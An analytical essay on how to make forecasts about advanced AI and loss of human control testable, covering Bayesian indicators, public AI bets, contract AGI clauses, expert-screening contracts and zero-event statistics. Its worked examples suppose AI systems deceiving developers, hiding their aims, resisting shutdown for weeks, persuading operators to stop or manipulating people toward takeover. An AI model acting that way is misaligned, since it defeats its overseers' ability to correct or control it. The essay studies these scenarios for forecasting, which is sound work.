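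According to Lawfare's review, the book's thesis rests on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question will be answered year by year, so it is the natural one for a pessimist to make predictions about. For example, a pessimist might predict that, under a fixed set of tests, the share of models caught deceiving their developers will rise with each generation.

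### What would refute the sceptics

Sceptics face the same demand. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned* observes that they don't share a single argument either. Some think alignment is easy, while others think it is hard but that people can control a misaligned AI. They all expect developers to build AI, test it and make it safe, as they have done with other technologies. A sceptic who switches from "models are aligned" to "we can control them anyway" after a bad result can avoid refutation in much the same way as a pessimist.

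Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a normal technology, and they have named a development that would not fit that view. In a November 2025 article with members of the *AI 2027* team, they agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. This is a real commitment, but people dispute what counts as strong AGI. Their expectation that AI will take decades to spread through the economy is easier to check.

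Barnett and colleagues are less specific about oversight. They expect people to be able to "observe problems, iterate, and course-correct", but they name no failure that would show this to be wrong. Such a failure might be a serious fault that returns after several attempts to fix it, or one that developers discover only years after release. They also describe today's misbehaviour as rare without saying how common it would have to become to matter.

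These are examples of observations that would count against each side within a few years:

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Today's training methods produce alien drives | In unfamiliar situations chosen by independent testers, models behave as people would |
| Misaligned models hide their aims | A method that reliably finds aims planted by researchers finds none in released models |
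| AI is a normal technology | Within five years, AI does most of the paid work of 2026 better than people |
| Oversight will suffice | Independent testers plant dangerous faults in models, and developers miss most of them |

None of these tests would settle the dispute alone. Developers might catch every planted fault and still miss one that arose naturally, because people can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of. A pessimist could fairly raise this objection before the test. If developers then missed most of the planted faults, a sceptic could fairly reply that planted faults are harder to find than real ones only if the sceptic had also said so in advance.

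## Repairing an indicator and what the repair costs

To repair a claim, the forecaster has to name an observation that would count against it and settle, before the result is in, everything that people could argue about afterwards. Every part of the running example, "When AI systems start doing real scientific research on their own, loss of human control will be close", needs this work.

### The running example, repaired

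| Part | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | "Real scientific research on their own" | Papers in machine learning that an AI system writes from a one-page question, with no human help after it starts |
| Threshold | None | On at least 10 of 20 questions, the paper is good enough for a named conference |
| Procedure | None | One test of one publicly available system, with secret questions, one attempt at each and $10,000 of computing per attempt |
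| Judge | None | Three researchers with no financial interest in AI, who also receive 20 papers by people and don't know which are which |
| Further event | "Loss of human control" | An AI system keeps running for 30 days after its operators start trying to shut it down |
| Dates | "When" and "close" | December 2028 for the test, and the four years from 2029 to 2032 for the further event |
| Conditions | None | Neither the United States nor China bans AI systems from doing AI research before 2033 |
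| If the sign appears | Loss of control "will be close" | The probability of the further event rises from 10% to 18% |
| If it doesn't appear | Nothing | The probability falls from 10% to 6% |

The last two rows come from Bayes' rule. The forecaster starts with a 10% probability that an AI system will escape its operators in this way. They think the tested system has a 60% chance of passing if an escape is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. Then

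P(pass) = 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.33

P(escape | pass) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 0.18

P(escape | fail) = 0.04 / 0.67 ≈ 0.06.

The last row commits the forecaster to lowering the estimate if the system fails. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, also states in advance what would change its grades. Its verdict on one forecast changes to "wrong" if, by the end of 2026, leading models still can't complete most entry-level knowledge work without human cleanup.

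The condition about a ban applies only to the inference. If either country enacts one, the forecaster can withdraw the 18% and the 6%, but the system still passes or fails the test. Anyone can look up whether a ban exists, so the forecaster can't invent one later.

Some choices in the new version have reasons. Machine learning is more relevant than geology because many people who fear a loss of control expect it to come from AI that improves AI. Allowing only one attempt rules out the excuse that another try would have worked. Other choices are arbitrary, such as 30 days rather than 20, or $10,000 rather than $20,000.

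The threshold of 10 papers is also arbitrary, and small changes to it greatly change the chance of passing. If a system writes a good enough paper half the time, and its attempts are independent, it has an 87% chance of reaching 8 papers, a 59% chance of reaching 10 and a 25% chance of reaching 12. The testers should therefore publish the number of successful papers as well as the verdict.

The verdict also depends on how good a paper has to be. Bove (2026) reports in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* that AI's work was just "minimally sufficient" most of the time. An employer who needs adequate work would pass it, but one who needs excellent work would not.

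Adding detail to an indicator can create new loopholes. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives a 90% probability that AI agents will do software tasks of eight hours or more, at a 50% success rate, by the end of March 2027. The forecast relies on METR's evaluation "and/or other publicly available evaluations", so if two evaluators disagreed, each side could cite the result that supported its view. An indicator can also include a number and still depend on a vague term. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, someone defined AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a reply asked whether plumbing is knowledge work.

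### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who disagree about AI, made a repair of this kind on 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they bet on whether AI systems will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if the systems can, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if they can't.

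At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to expect to break even (20,000 / 22,000). But each man has promised to donate his own stake whatever happens, so the result only determines who picks the charities.

| Task | A point left to the judges |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers | How to test whether a system knows when to laugh |
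| Read new novels and reliably answer questions about them | How many wrong answers "reliably" allows |
| Write biographies and obituaries as good as the *New York Times* obituaries | Which invented details are "obvious" |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | How many games to try, and how many hours to allow |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Whom a brief has to persuade |
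| Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines | How long to look for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | What counts as Pulitzer calibre |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | What counts as Oscar calibre |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Whether mathematics counts, since it has no Nobel Prize |
| Translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check | How much background reading a proof may need |

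The two men agree on the judges, who have "broad discretion" and can consult anyone. The judges may take months to decide whether a task is technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can therefore count even if no system has done it, which brings back the ambiguity of "could".

The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, and a footnote now proposes a test that requires success on all 20 papers, drawn from different areas. This is a severe standard, because a system that translates 95% of papers correctly would pass only 36% of the time (0.95^20). The footnote also limits the background reading to "N [TBA]" pages, without giving a value for N.

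Three of the ten tasks require a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery, so AI can't complete eight without at least one of them, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out. If AI completes the other seven and each of these three has an independent 10% chance of satisfying the judges, Brundage has a 27% chance of winning. If more lenient judges raise each chance to 30%, his chance of winning rises to 66%.

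The bet is still open. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters at one point gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Looking back on 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". Even someone who had followed the bet closely could only put the count between zero and four.

The judges may face results like one from November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

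Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but wrote that Alpöge had guided the models extensively for months and that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof. He wasn't discussing the bet, but by his description the proof would meet neither "little or no human involvement" nor "paradigm-shifting". A judge who believed the models could have managed with much less guidance might disagree about the first, since the terms concern what is feasible.

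The judges' discretion also has an advantage, because it lets them reject a system that passes by a trick. Under a fixed scoring rule, they would have to accept it.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a test for AGI because a clause in their contract attached financial consequences to achieving it. The programmer Simon Willison traces the history of that clause, including an earlier standard of about $100 billion in profits.

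Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, Azure, would last until AGI.

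OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. A panel is a sensible way to handle that conflict of interest. But the announcement named no members, test or deadline for a verdict, so the panel would have had to settle the definition of AGI as well as apply it.

Six months later, on 27 April 2026, the companies removed the problem. Microsoft (2026) announced that the revenue share would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI published the same terms, and neither announcement mentions AGI.

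This was a good repair for a contract, because both companies can now plan around dates that nobody can dispute. But reaching 2030 gives no evidence about AGI, because the year will come whether or not AGI has been developed by then, so its likelihood ratio as an indicator is exactly 1.

### Narrower milestones

Others want to replace "AGI" with something more specific rather than just drop it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Like the Bay Area in Irving's analogy, the term gave people a useful direction only while they were far away.

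Toner advises anyone who expects a sudden change to say which milestone will trigger it and why. Fully automated AI research could lead to an explosion in AI's abilities, and AI as adaptable as people could cause massive, permanent job losses. AI could dispense with people once it no longer needs them to supply its energy and chips. If AI became conscious, people should treat it very differently.

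This advice separates predictions that are combined under the word AGI, and it attaches an inference to each milestone. The milestones still need repair, because "as adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans, and there is no agreed way to observe consciousness in a machine.

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, which Ajeya Cotra edits, develops the third of these milestones into a "self-sufficient AI population". This means AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population would more likely than not exist within ten years. She expected many people who say AGI is already here to find her forecast absurd, which is a good sign that the milestone brings out a real disagreement.

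The milestone also has a clear link to the danger it is meant to indicate, because AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply would soon stop running. But Cotra accepts that AI might take over while it still depends on people, by manipulating or coercing them, so the lack of a self-sufficient AI population doesn't rule out a takeover.

Nobody can run the full test, because it requires everyone to die. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining workers are replaceable. Testers could shut people out of one data centre for a month and see whether its machines keep running. The result would be easy to check, but the trial would leave out the mines and chip factories.

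### Setting a low and a high bar

A forecaster can reduce the arbitrariness of a single threshold by setting two. In January 2026 Cotra chose five areas and described two achievements in each, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and another with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored them on 13 August:

| Area | Low bar (80%) | By August | High bar (20%) | By August |
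|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player after 50 hours of *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not met, but close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not met |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not met |
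| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably met |

Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would meet about five of the ten bars by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August it had clearly met two and arguably met two more, and she concluded that progress was somewhat faster than she had expected.

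The pairs are more informative than five single thresholds would be. Knowing only that AI can play *Pokémon* leaves open whether it plays every game well, and its failure to meet the high bar shows that it doesn't. Naming the high bar in advance also protects a sceptic who cites it later from being accused of moving the goalposts.

Scoring against two bars still requires judgement. Cotra thought afterwards that she had set the two video bars too close together. In mathematics, AI had found proofs for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write a paper alone. Cotra counted the mathematics bar as beaten "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. She judged her own forecasts and had two AI models do much of the scoring, and the models scored the birthday party differently.

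### Exactness against relevance

The main drawback of a repair is that making a proxy more exact often makes it easier to meet without the thing it stands for. Litt discovered this in a bet of his own, made in March 2025, when he staked $750 against $250 from Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, gives the terms. By March 2030, AI would have to autonomously produce number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, was publishing in 2025, using at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge.

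In February 2026, Litt expected to lose his bet (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He conceded in August, before *Annals* had accepted any AI-generated paper, because he thought one would come very soon. He told Be Giant in an interview (*Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*) that he had imagined that a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. He now calls this "definitely not true", because the models' best work covers only a small part of what mathematicians do.

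Litt's terms were exact enough for him to concede without dispute, but the inference behind them failed. A person who writes one such paper usually has a wide range of mathematical skills, but the models lacked many of those skills and compensated with superhuman ability in others.

Exact tests also tend to favour AI from the start. Cotra notes that she picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. This is probably because developers can check a well-specified task automatically and train on it many times.

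A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an even more exact indicator, because a computer can check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that people had named no other mathematical result so often in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at building AI. Marcus argues that the methods depended on Lean and its library of over two million lines of mathematics, which are of little use in biology or business. The indicator did not specify how much human help was allowed or what a proof would show about other fields, so both men can fit the proof into their existing views.

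A list of varied tasks can help, but only if the threshold requires success on different kinds of task. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes an earlier bet in which Besiroglu bet on slower progress. Its milestones included a score above 80% on a programming benchmark, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that reliably washes dishes. He would lose if more than one milestone was met by the end of 2025, so the programming and mathematics milestones could decide the bet even if no robot could reliably wash dishes.

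Exactness doesn't always have this drawback. A flood gauge is exact and remains a good sign of flooding, because publishing a threshold doesn't affect how high the river rises. But AI companies have commercial reasons to reach published thresholds.

The repaired example is vulnerable to the same problem. A company could train a system on thousands of one-page questions and on reviewers' comments about past papers. The system might then write 12 acceptable papers but be unable to choose a question worth asking or notice that a whole line of work was mistaken. Most people would not call that "real scientific research on their own". Conversely, the system a company sells could fail the test while an unreleased one transforms the company's research.

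Suppose such training raises the chance of a pass to 90% if an escape is coming and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of a pass then falls from 2 to 1.125. A pass would raise the probability of an escape from 10% to only 11%, even though the indicator's wording is unchanged. The forecaster would have to announce these new figures before the test, or the 18% in the table would be misleading.

The testers can restore some of the test's relevance by asking the system to choose its own questions and checking whether other laboratories can repeat its results. But they would then need a judge to decide which questions were worth asking, and they would wait a year or more for the answer.

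### How an ignorant expert survives a falsifiable claim

An exact claim that survives its test may still come from someone who knows nothing. *Falsifiability*, an economics paper by Olszewski and Sandroni, shows this with an urn that holds balls of up to n colours. Alice wants to know what is in the urn, and Bob says he has looked. She follows Popper's advice and requires him to name a colour she cannot draw. She gives him a reward u, and he pays a penalty d if she draws that colour.

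Suppose there are 20 colours, the reward is 1, the penalty is 15, and Bob has never seen inside the urn. If he simply says "red", he risks a loss of 14, because every ball may be red. But if he picks one of the 20 colours at random, the chance that he has named the colour Alice draws is 1/20, whatever the urn holds. His expected gain is

u − d/n = 1 − 15/20 = 0.25.

Alice could deter guessing by raising the penalty above 20. But an honest expert who had found equal numbers of all 20 colours would refuse the contract too, because he would still have to call one of them impossible and Alice would refute him one time in 20. Any penalty low enough for honest experts to accept in every case is also low enough for Bob to accept. Requiring experts to rule out several colours doesn't help, because it raises the risk for the honest expert just as it does for Bob.

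The general theorem is about an endless series of observations. A theory assigns probabilities to the next observation based on the record so far. It is falsifiable if, after every finite record, it assigns zero probability to some finite continuation. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any reward, however small, and any penalty, however large, Bob can pick a falsifiable theory at random so that his expected gain is positive whatever happens.

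Coin tosses show how this works. Bob divides the future into blocks of 10 tosses, then 11, then 12 and so on. For each block he picks one sequence of heads and tails at random and declares it impossible. His theory is falsifiable, since there is always another forbidden sequence ahead. But the chance that any of them ever occurs is at most

1/2^10 + 1/2^11 + 1/2^12 + … = 1/2^9 = 1/512.

Bob therefore profits on average if the penalty is less than 512 times the reward. If the penalty is larger, he starts with longer blocks.

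The theorem assumes that each observation has finitely many possible outcomes and that Bob announces one theory before seeing any data. He may choose it at random, without Alice knowing. Most of the other assumptions favour Alice: she can go on testing forever, Bob cares about distant penalties as much as immediate ones, and he judges every plan by its worst possible outcome. Bluffing works even under these conditions, so it also works if Alice runs out of data. The theorem shows that demanding falsifiability doesn't keep out people who are pretending to know, but it doesn't make falsifiability useless for judging a theory from an honest person who wants to know if it is wrong.

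Paying an expert afterwards if the data agree with his theory doesn't keep out uninformed experts, because he would rather announce a random theory than pay even a tiny cost to learn the truth.

### A contract that screens experts

Olszewski and Sandroni found a contract that an informed expert accepts and an ignorant one refuses. They explain it with Popper's swans. Bob announces a theory that gives a probability for the colour of each swan. Alice uses it to work out a number m, large enough that the theory gives at most a 1% chance that the first non-white swan will appear after at least m white ones. She pays Bob 0.1 at once and charges him 1 if that happens.

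If Bob knows the true probabilities, he expects to gain at least 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. If he is guessing, m depends on the theory he picks. However he randomises his pick, there is a number M large enough that m is below it at least 90% of the time. If the first swan that isn't white arrives just after M white ones, he expects to lose at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Bob judges plans by their worst outcome, so he refuses if he is guessing.

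The contract imposes a penalty if an event occurs that is very unlikely, rather than impossible, under the theory, much as Cournot's principle suggests. But a guesser is penalized only in histories of this one kind, so a less cautious one could accept the contract, expect some other history and usually keep the money.

*Redeeming Falsifiability?*, by Mark Whitmeyer and Kun Zhang, defends the ordinary demand for falsifiable claims by changing what an informed expert can do. In the original urn example, nobody can learn more before the draw. Whitmeyer and Zhang let the informed expert, but not the ignorant one, investigate further at a cost.

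In one of their examples there are two possible outcomes, and the expert has to name the one that won't happen. The reward is 250, the penalty is 600, and a signal that is right three times in four costs 50. An ignorant expert who guesses can secure no more than 250 − 300 = −50, so he refuses. An informed expert who starts at even odds buys the signal and expects

250 − 600 × 1/4 − 50 = 50.

An informed expert who already thinks one outcome is at least two thirds likely expects 50 or more without buying anything. The falsifiable claim now separates the two kinds of expert, because real experts can find out more.

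The reply depends on how the ignorant expert thinks. If he is 90% sure of one outcome for no good reason, he expects 250 − 60 = 190 and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if Alice doesn't know what an ignorant expert believes, no contract attracts every informed expert and deters every ignorant one. She can deter ignorant experts with most beliefs, but only if informed ones can always investigate further. Penalties of this kind may therefore deter AI forecasters who know they are guessing, but not those who are sincerely overconfident.

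### Tests that a false claim would fail

Suppose a forecaster predicts that unemployment in the United States will not be exactly 7.3% in March 2029. Unemployment is officially measured, and a figure of 7.3% would prove the prediction wrong, but the prediction would almost certainly hold even if the forecaster knew nothing about the economy. Useful evidence for a claim comes from a test that the claim would probably fail if it were false.

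The repaired example falls short of this standard even if nobody trains for the test. The system has a 30% chance of passing if no escape is coming, so a pass raises the probability of an escape only to 18%. Suppose that in the stricter version, where the system chooses its own questions and other laboratories repeat its results, it has a 40% chance of passing if an escape is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. A pass would then raise the probability from 10% to 47% (0.04 / 0.085). But the 40% and the 5% are the forecaster's guesses, and there is no record of such escapes to check them against.

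## What cannot be repaired when the event has no precedent

Better wording made the occurrence claim in the repaired example exact, but it can't supply that record. Testing the inference directly would require comparing AI systems that later escaped with systems that didn't.

### The missing half of the likelihood ratio

Even if an event has never happened, people can estimate a sign's false-alarm rate by counting the times the sign appeared and the event didn't follow. But the sign's likelihood ratio also depends on how often the sign appears before the event, and they have no cases from which to count that.

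Doctors face a similar gap with a new test for a very rare disease. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a screening programme for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 newborn in 250,000. The first 13,000 babies tested negative, and then Smith's daughter, Casey, tested positive. If the test never gives false alarms, she certainly had the disorder. If it gives one for every 13,000 healthy babies, her chance of having it was 4.9%, and if it gives three, her chance was 1.7%. The screening record was compatible with all three false-alarm rates. Smith and colleagues combined the record with what the test's developers knew and estimated her chance at 5.3%. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

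The programme had found no sick babies, so Smith and colleagues assumed the test would detect every case. This assumption mattered little, because the test's developers had reason to think it sensitive. Even if the test missed one sick baby in ten, the 4.9% would fall only to 4.5%.

Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence in a sign of AI disaster. Suppose evaluators saw a certain sign in 5 of 100 AI systems, none of which caused a disaster. The false-alarm rate is then about 5%. Someone who gives the next system a 10% chance of causing a disaster would update as follows:

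| How often the sign precedes a disaster | Probability if it appears | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 67% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the time | 10% | 10% |
| 1% of the time | 2.2% | 10.4% |

The evaluators can't tell from their hundred systems which row is right. The last row is possible too. For example, dangerous systems that conceal their aims might openly disobey less often than harmless ones.

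Even false alarms can be counted only if the inference has a deadline. In the repaired example, a pass in December 2028 can't be counted as a false alarm until the end of 2032. Without that deadline, the forecaster could call every false alarm an early warning.

### Thirty years without a disaster

A record without events still limits how large the risk can be. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. If a complication hasn't occurred in n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n (the rule of three).

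*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact version. Applied to 30 years without a disaster, it finds the yearly risk p at which so long a calm would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

After thirty years without a disaster, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the yearly risk at 3/30, or 10%. This is not an estimate, since a risk of zero fits the record even better. But the record can't rule out a yearly risk of 9.5%, which adds up to a 63% chance of disaster within ten years. Lowering the limit to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a disaster.

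Outside knowledge can narrow the range of plausible rates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for X-ray scans that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the reaction rate at 1.8%. An older dye had caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor who starts from that figure can bring the limit down to 0.11%. But this uses the older dye as a precedent, and anyone looking for a precedent for AI faces the reference class problem.

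Winkler and colleagues also show that starting assumptions meant to be neutral give different results when there are few cases. With 20 patients and no reactions, the upper limit on the reaction rate ranges from almost zero to 13%, depending on the assumption.

### When the risk is not constant

The limit of 10% a year holds only if the risk is the same every year. If the risk instead doubles every year as AI systems become more capable, next year carries about as much risk as the past thirty years combined. Those thirty years could have carried a combined risk of up to 95% and still left a 5% chance of no event, so the record rules out only a risk above about 95% for next year.

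Karnofsky similarly thinks that a few decades without transformative AI are only slight evidence against its arrival in the next decade or next few decades.

Changing conditions can also make a false-alarm rate inaccurate. If the hundred systems in the earlier example were all too weak to cause a disaster, the 5% is the rate for weak systems, and a stronger system might show the same sign far more or less often. Evaluators can keep measuring the rate as systems improve, but they will always be measuring systems that have existed for a while.

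Whether past trends can predict an unprecedented event is partly a question about history. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about whether AGI will transform society are mostly about how technology changes over long periods, rather than about the technology itself. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Even accurate coal figures would not have been enough to support that conclusion.

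Fisher and Severini also report that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and calls himself "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini may underrate technical evidence, since measurements of how quickly AI improves help predict when AGI will arrive. But these measurements can't establish that a relationship found in today's systems will hold in much stronger ones.

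### Predictions that only survivors can check

The prediction "Everyone will be dead by the end of 2035" is falsifiable by Popper's standard, because one person alive on 1 January 2036 would refute it. But if it comes true, nobody will be left to confirm it. "AGI will arrive" has the opposite problem, since events can confirm it but never refute it.

The record of past predictions of the end of the world can't show how often a well-founded warning of extinction would come true. Sceptics often point out that all of these predictions have failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be left to read the record.

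The failed predictions still count against confident forecasters, just as missed dates count against confident forecasts of AGI. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors can use their survival as evidence, since they could not have observed any other outcome. But the forecasters made their predictions before the deadline, when either outcome was possible.

A bet on human extinction can work if the sceptic pays first. A sceptic might pay a pessimist $100 now and collect $200 in 2036 if they are both alive. Ignoring interest, the pessimist comes out ahead on average if the chance of extinction is above 50%. Taking the bet shows that the pessimist believes the prediction, but it doesn't give us a way to confirm it.

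Forecasters can also predict a disaster that would leave people alive to check the prediction, such as an AI system causing at least 10,000 deaths by the end of 2030. Going from 10,000 deaths to everyone's death would still require another inference without a precedent.

### Words for things nobody has seen

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that people can't define most words for things in the world completely enough to rule out every possible doubtful case, which he called open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his examples. If an animal that looked and purred like a cat grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, people wouldn't know whether to call it a cat. If a metal passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation, they would have to decide whether it was gold.

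Open texture differs from vagueness because a cut-off can't settle cases nobody has imagined. Shapiro and Roberts discuss the word "mother", which caused little trouble until one woman could supply the egg and another carry the child.

The repaired example has this problem despite its exact limit of 30 days. Suppose the system persuades its operators on day 20 to stop trying to shut it down. Or suppose they delete it on day 5, but a new system trained on its output continues the same plan. Changing the limit to 20 or 40 days wouldn't settle whether either case counts, and someone who adds rules for both may still miss a third.

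Later research could settle doubtful cases of "AGI" or "loss of control" if these terms pick out natural kinds, as "gold" does. Gold is now defined by its atomic number, and many philosophers think the word referred to that kind of metal all along. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether nature has such fixed divisions, but they find open texture intuitively plausible for words such as "car" and "house", which name things people make. People also make AI systems, so in this respect they are closer to cars than to gold.

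When a new case makes a word's meaning unclear, people usually clarify it afterwards by deciding whether the word applies, letting it have two meanings, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother". A forecaster who waits until then can choose whichever interpretation keeps the forecast from being wrong. The best protection is to appoint a judge beforehand, as Marcus and Brundage did for their bet, although this leaves open how the judge will rule.

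*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for apparently thinking that only definitions can draw boundaries. If examples and shared habits can too, a judge who has ruled on many practice cases may be fairly predictable. Open texture is also usually harmless because strange cases are rare. It matters more for a new kind of AI system because nobody yet knows which cases will be strange.

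### Testing the steps in between

These limits apply to direct tests of the inference, and critics can fairly say that few scientific claims depend on direct tests alone. An inference usually rests on a theory with several steps. In the running example, someone might reason that automated research produces more work than people can check, that serious faults then get past them, that one of these faults makes a system resist shutdown, and that its resistance succeeds for 30 days. Suppose they give each step, if the earlier ones have happened, a probability of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The chance of an escape by this route is

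0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6%.

Researchers can test the second step now by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers miss. If good results lowered that step's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the total would fall to 1.2%, a fifth of the earlier estimate, without any escape having happened.

Weaker systems can provide evidence about the last two steps. Testers can try to shut down an AI agent in a sealed network and record how often it resists and for how long. If a theory correctly predicts these results for several generations of systems, its prediction for the next generation deserves more trust. The final extrapolation, from systems that can't escape to one that can, is still the weak point, because the ability to escape might itself change how a system behaves.

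Similar events offer some help too. Computer worms have kept spreading for years after people began trying to remove them, so a program doesn't need intelligence to outlast attempts to stop it. But applying this to AI systems again requires judging whether they are similar enough to worms to belong in the same reference class.

These methods give good reason to think we can learn something about an unprecedented event. They reduce the untested part of the inference but don't remove it.

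### Scoring forecasters against each other

People can reward forecasters for taking care even when there is no outcome to score their forecasts against. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with good track records into separate groups and pay each one for coming close to the other group's median answer. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea with questions that won't have an answer for a century. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the natural way to match them is to give the most accurate answer.

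The forecasters could also agree on a worse answer. If asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all say zero without doing any work and all collect the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that this strategy fails if everyone knows that at least one participant will always make a serious effort, and if they expect participants who research the question seriously to reach the same answer as each other.

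The first study tested the method on questions that did have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. A second competed to match the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group entered a prize draw in which accuracy didn't matter.

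| Group | People | Median error, best estimates | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

These are standardised errors, so lower is better. The two scored groups did not differ significantly on best estimates, and both beat the control group. When forecasters also had to say how high or low each quantity might go, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on the outcome (p = 0.03).

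The result is encouraging but covers forecasts less than four weeks ahead, on subjects with plenty of past data. It doesn't show that the method works for an unprecedented disaster.

The second study came closer to the case of an event with no precedent. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen expert forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would save from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, but their rankings for 2020 agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But both teams could read the same models and news reports, so they could also share the same mistakes.

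The forecasts of total deaths show how large such mistakes can be. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The estimates of lives saved can't be checked in a comparable way, because nobody can run 2020 again without a given policy.

The method also gives forecasters a reason to hide what they know. Someone who has noticed a danger that the other team will probably miss earns more by leaving it out. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5% (0.9^50). But experts who read the same papers don't search independently. In a survey after the second study, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had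 sometimes misreported their exact beliefs, though the average difference was only 15%.

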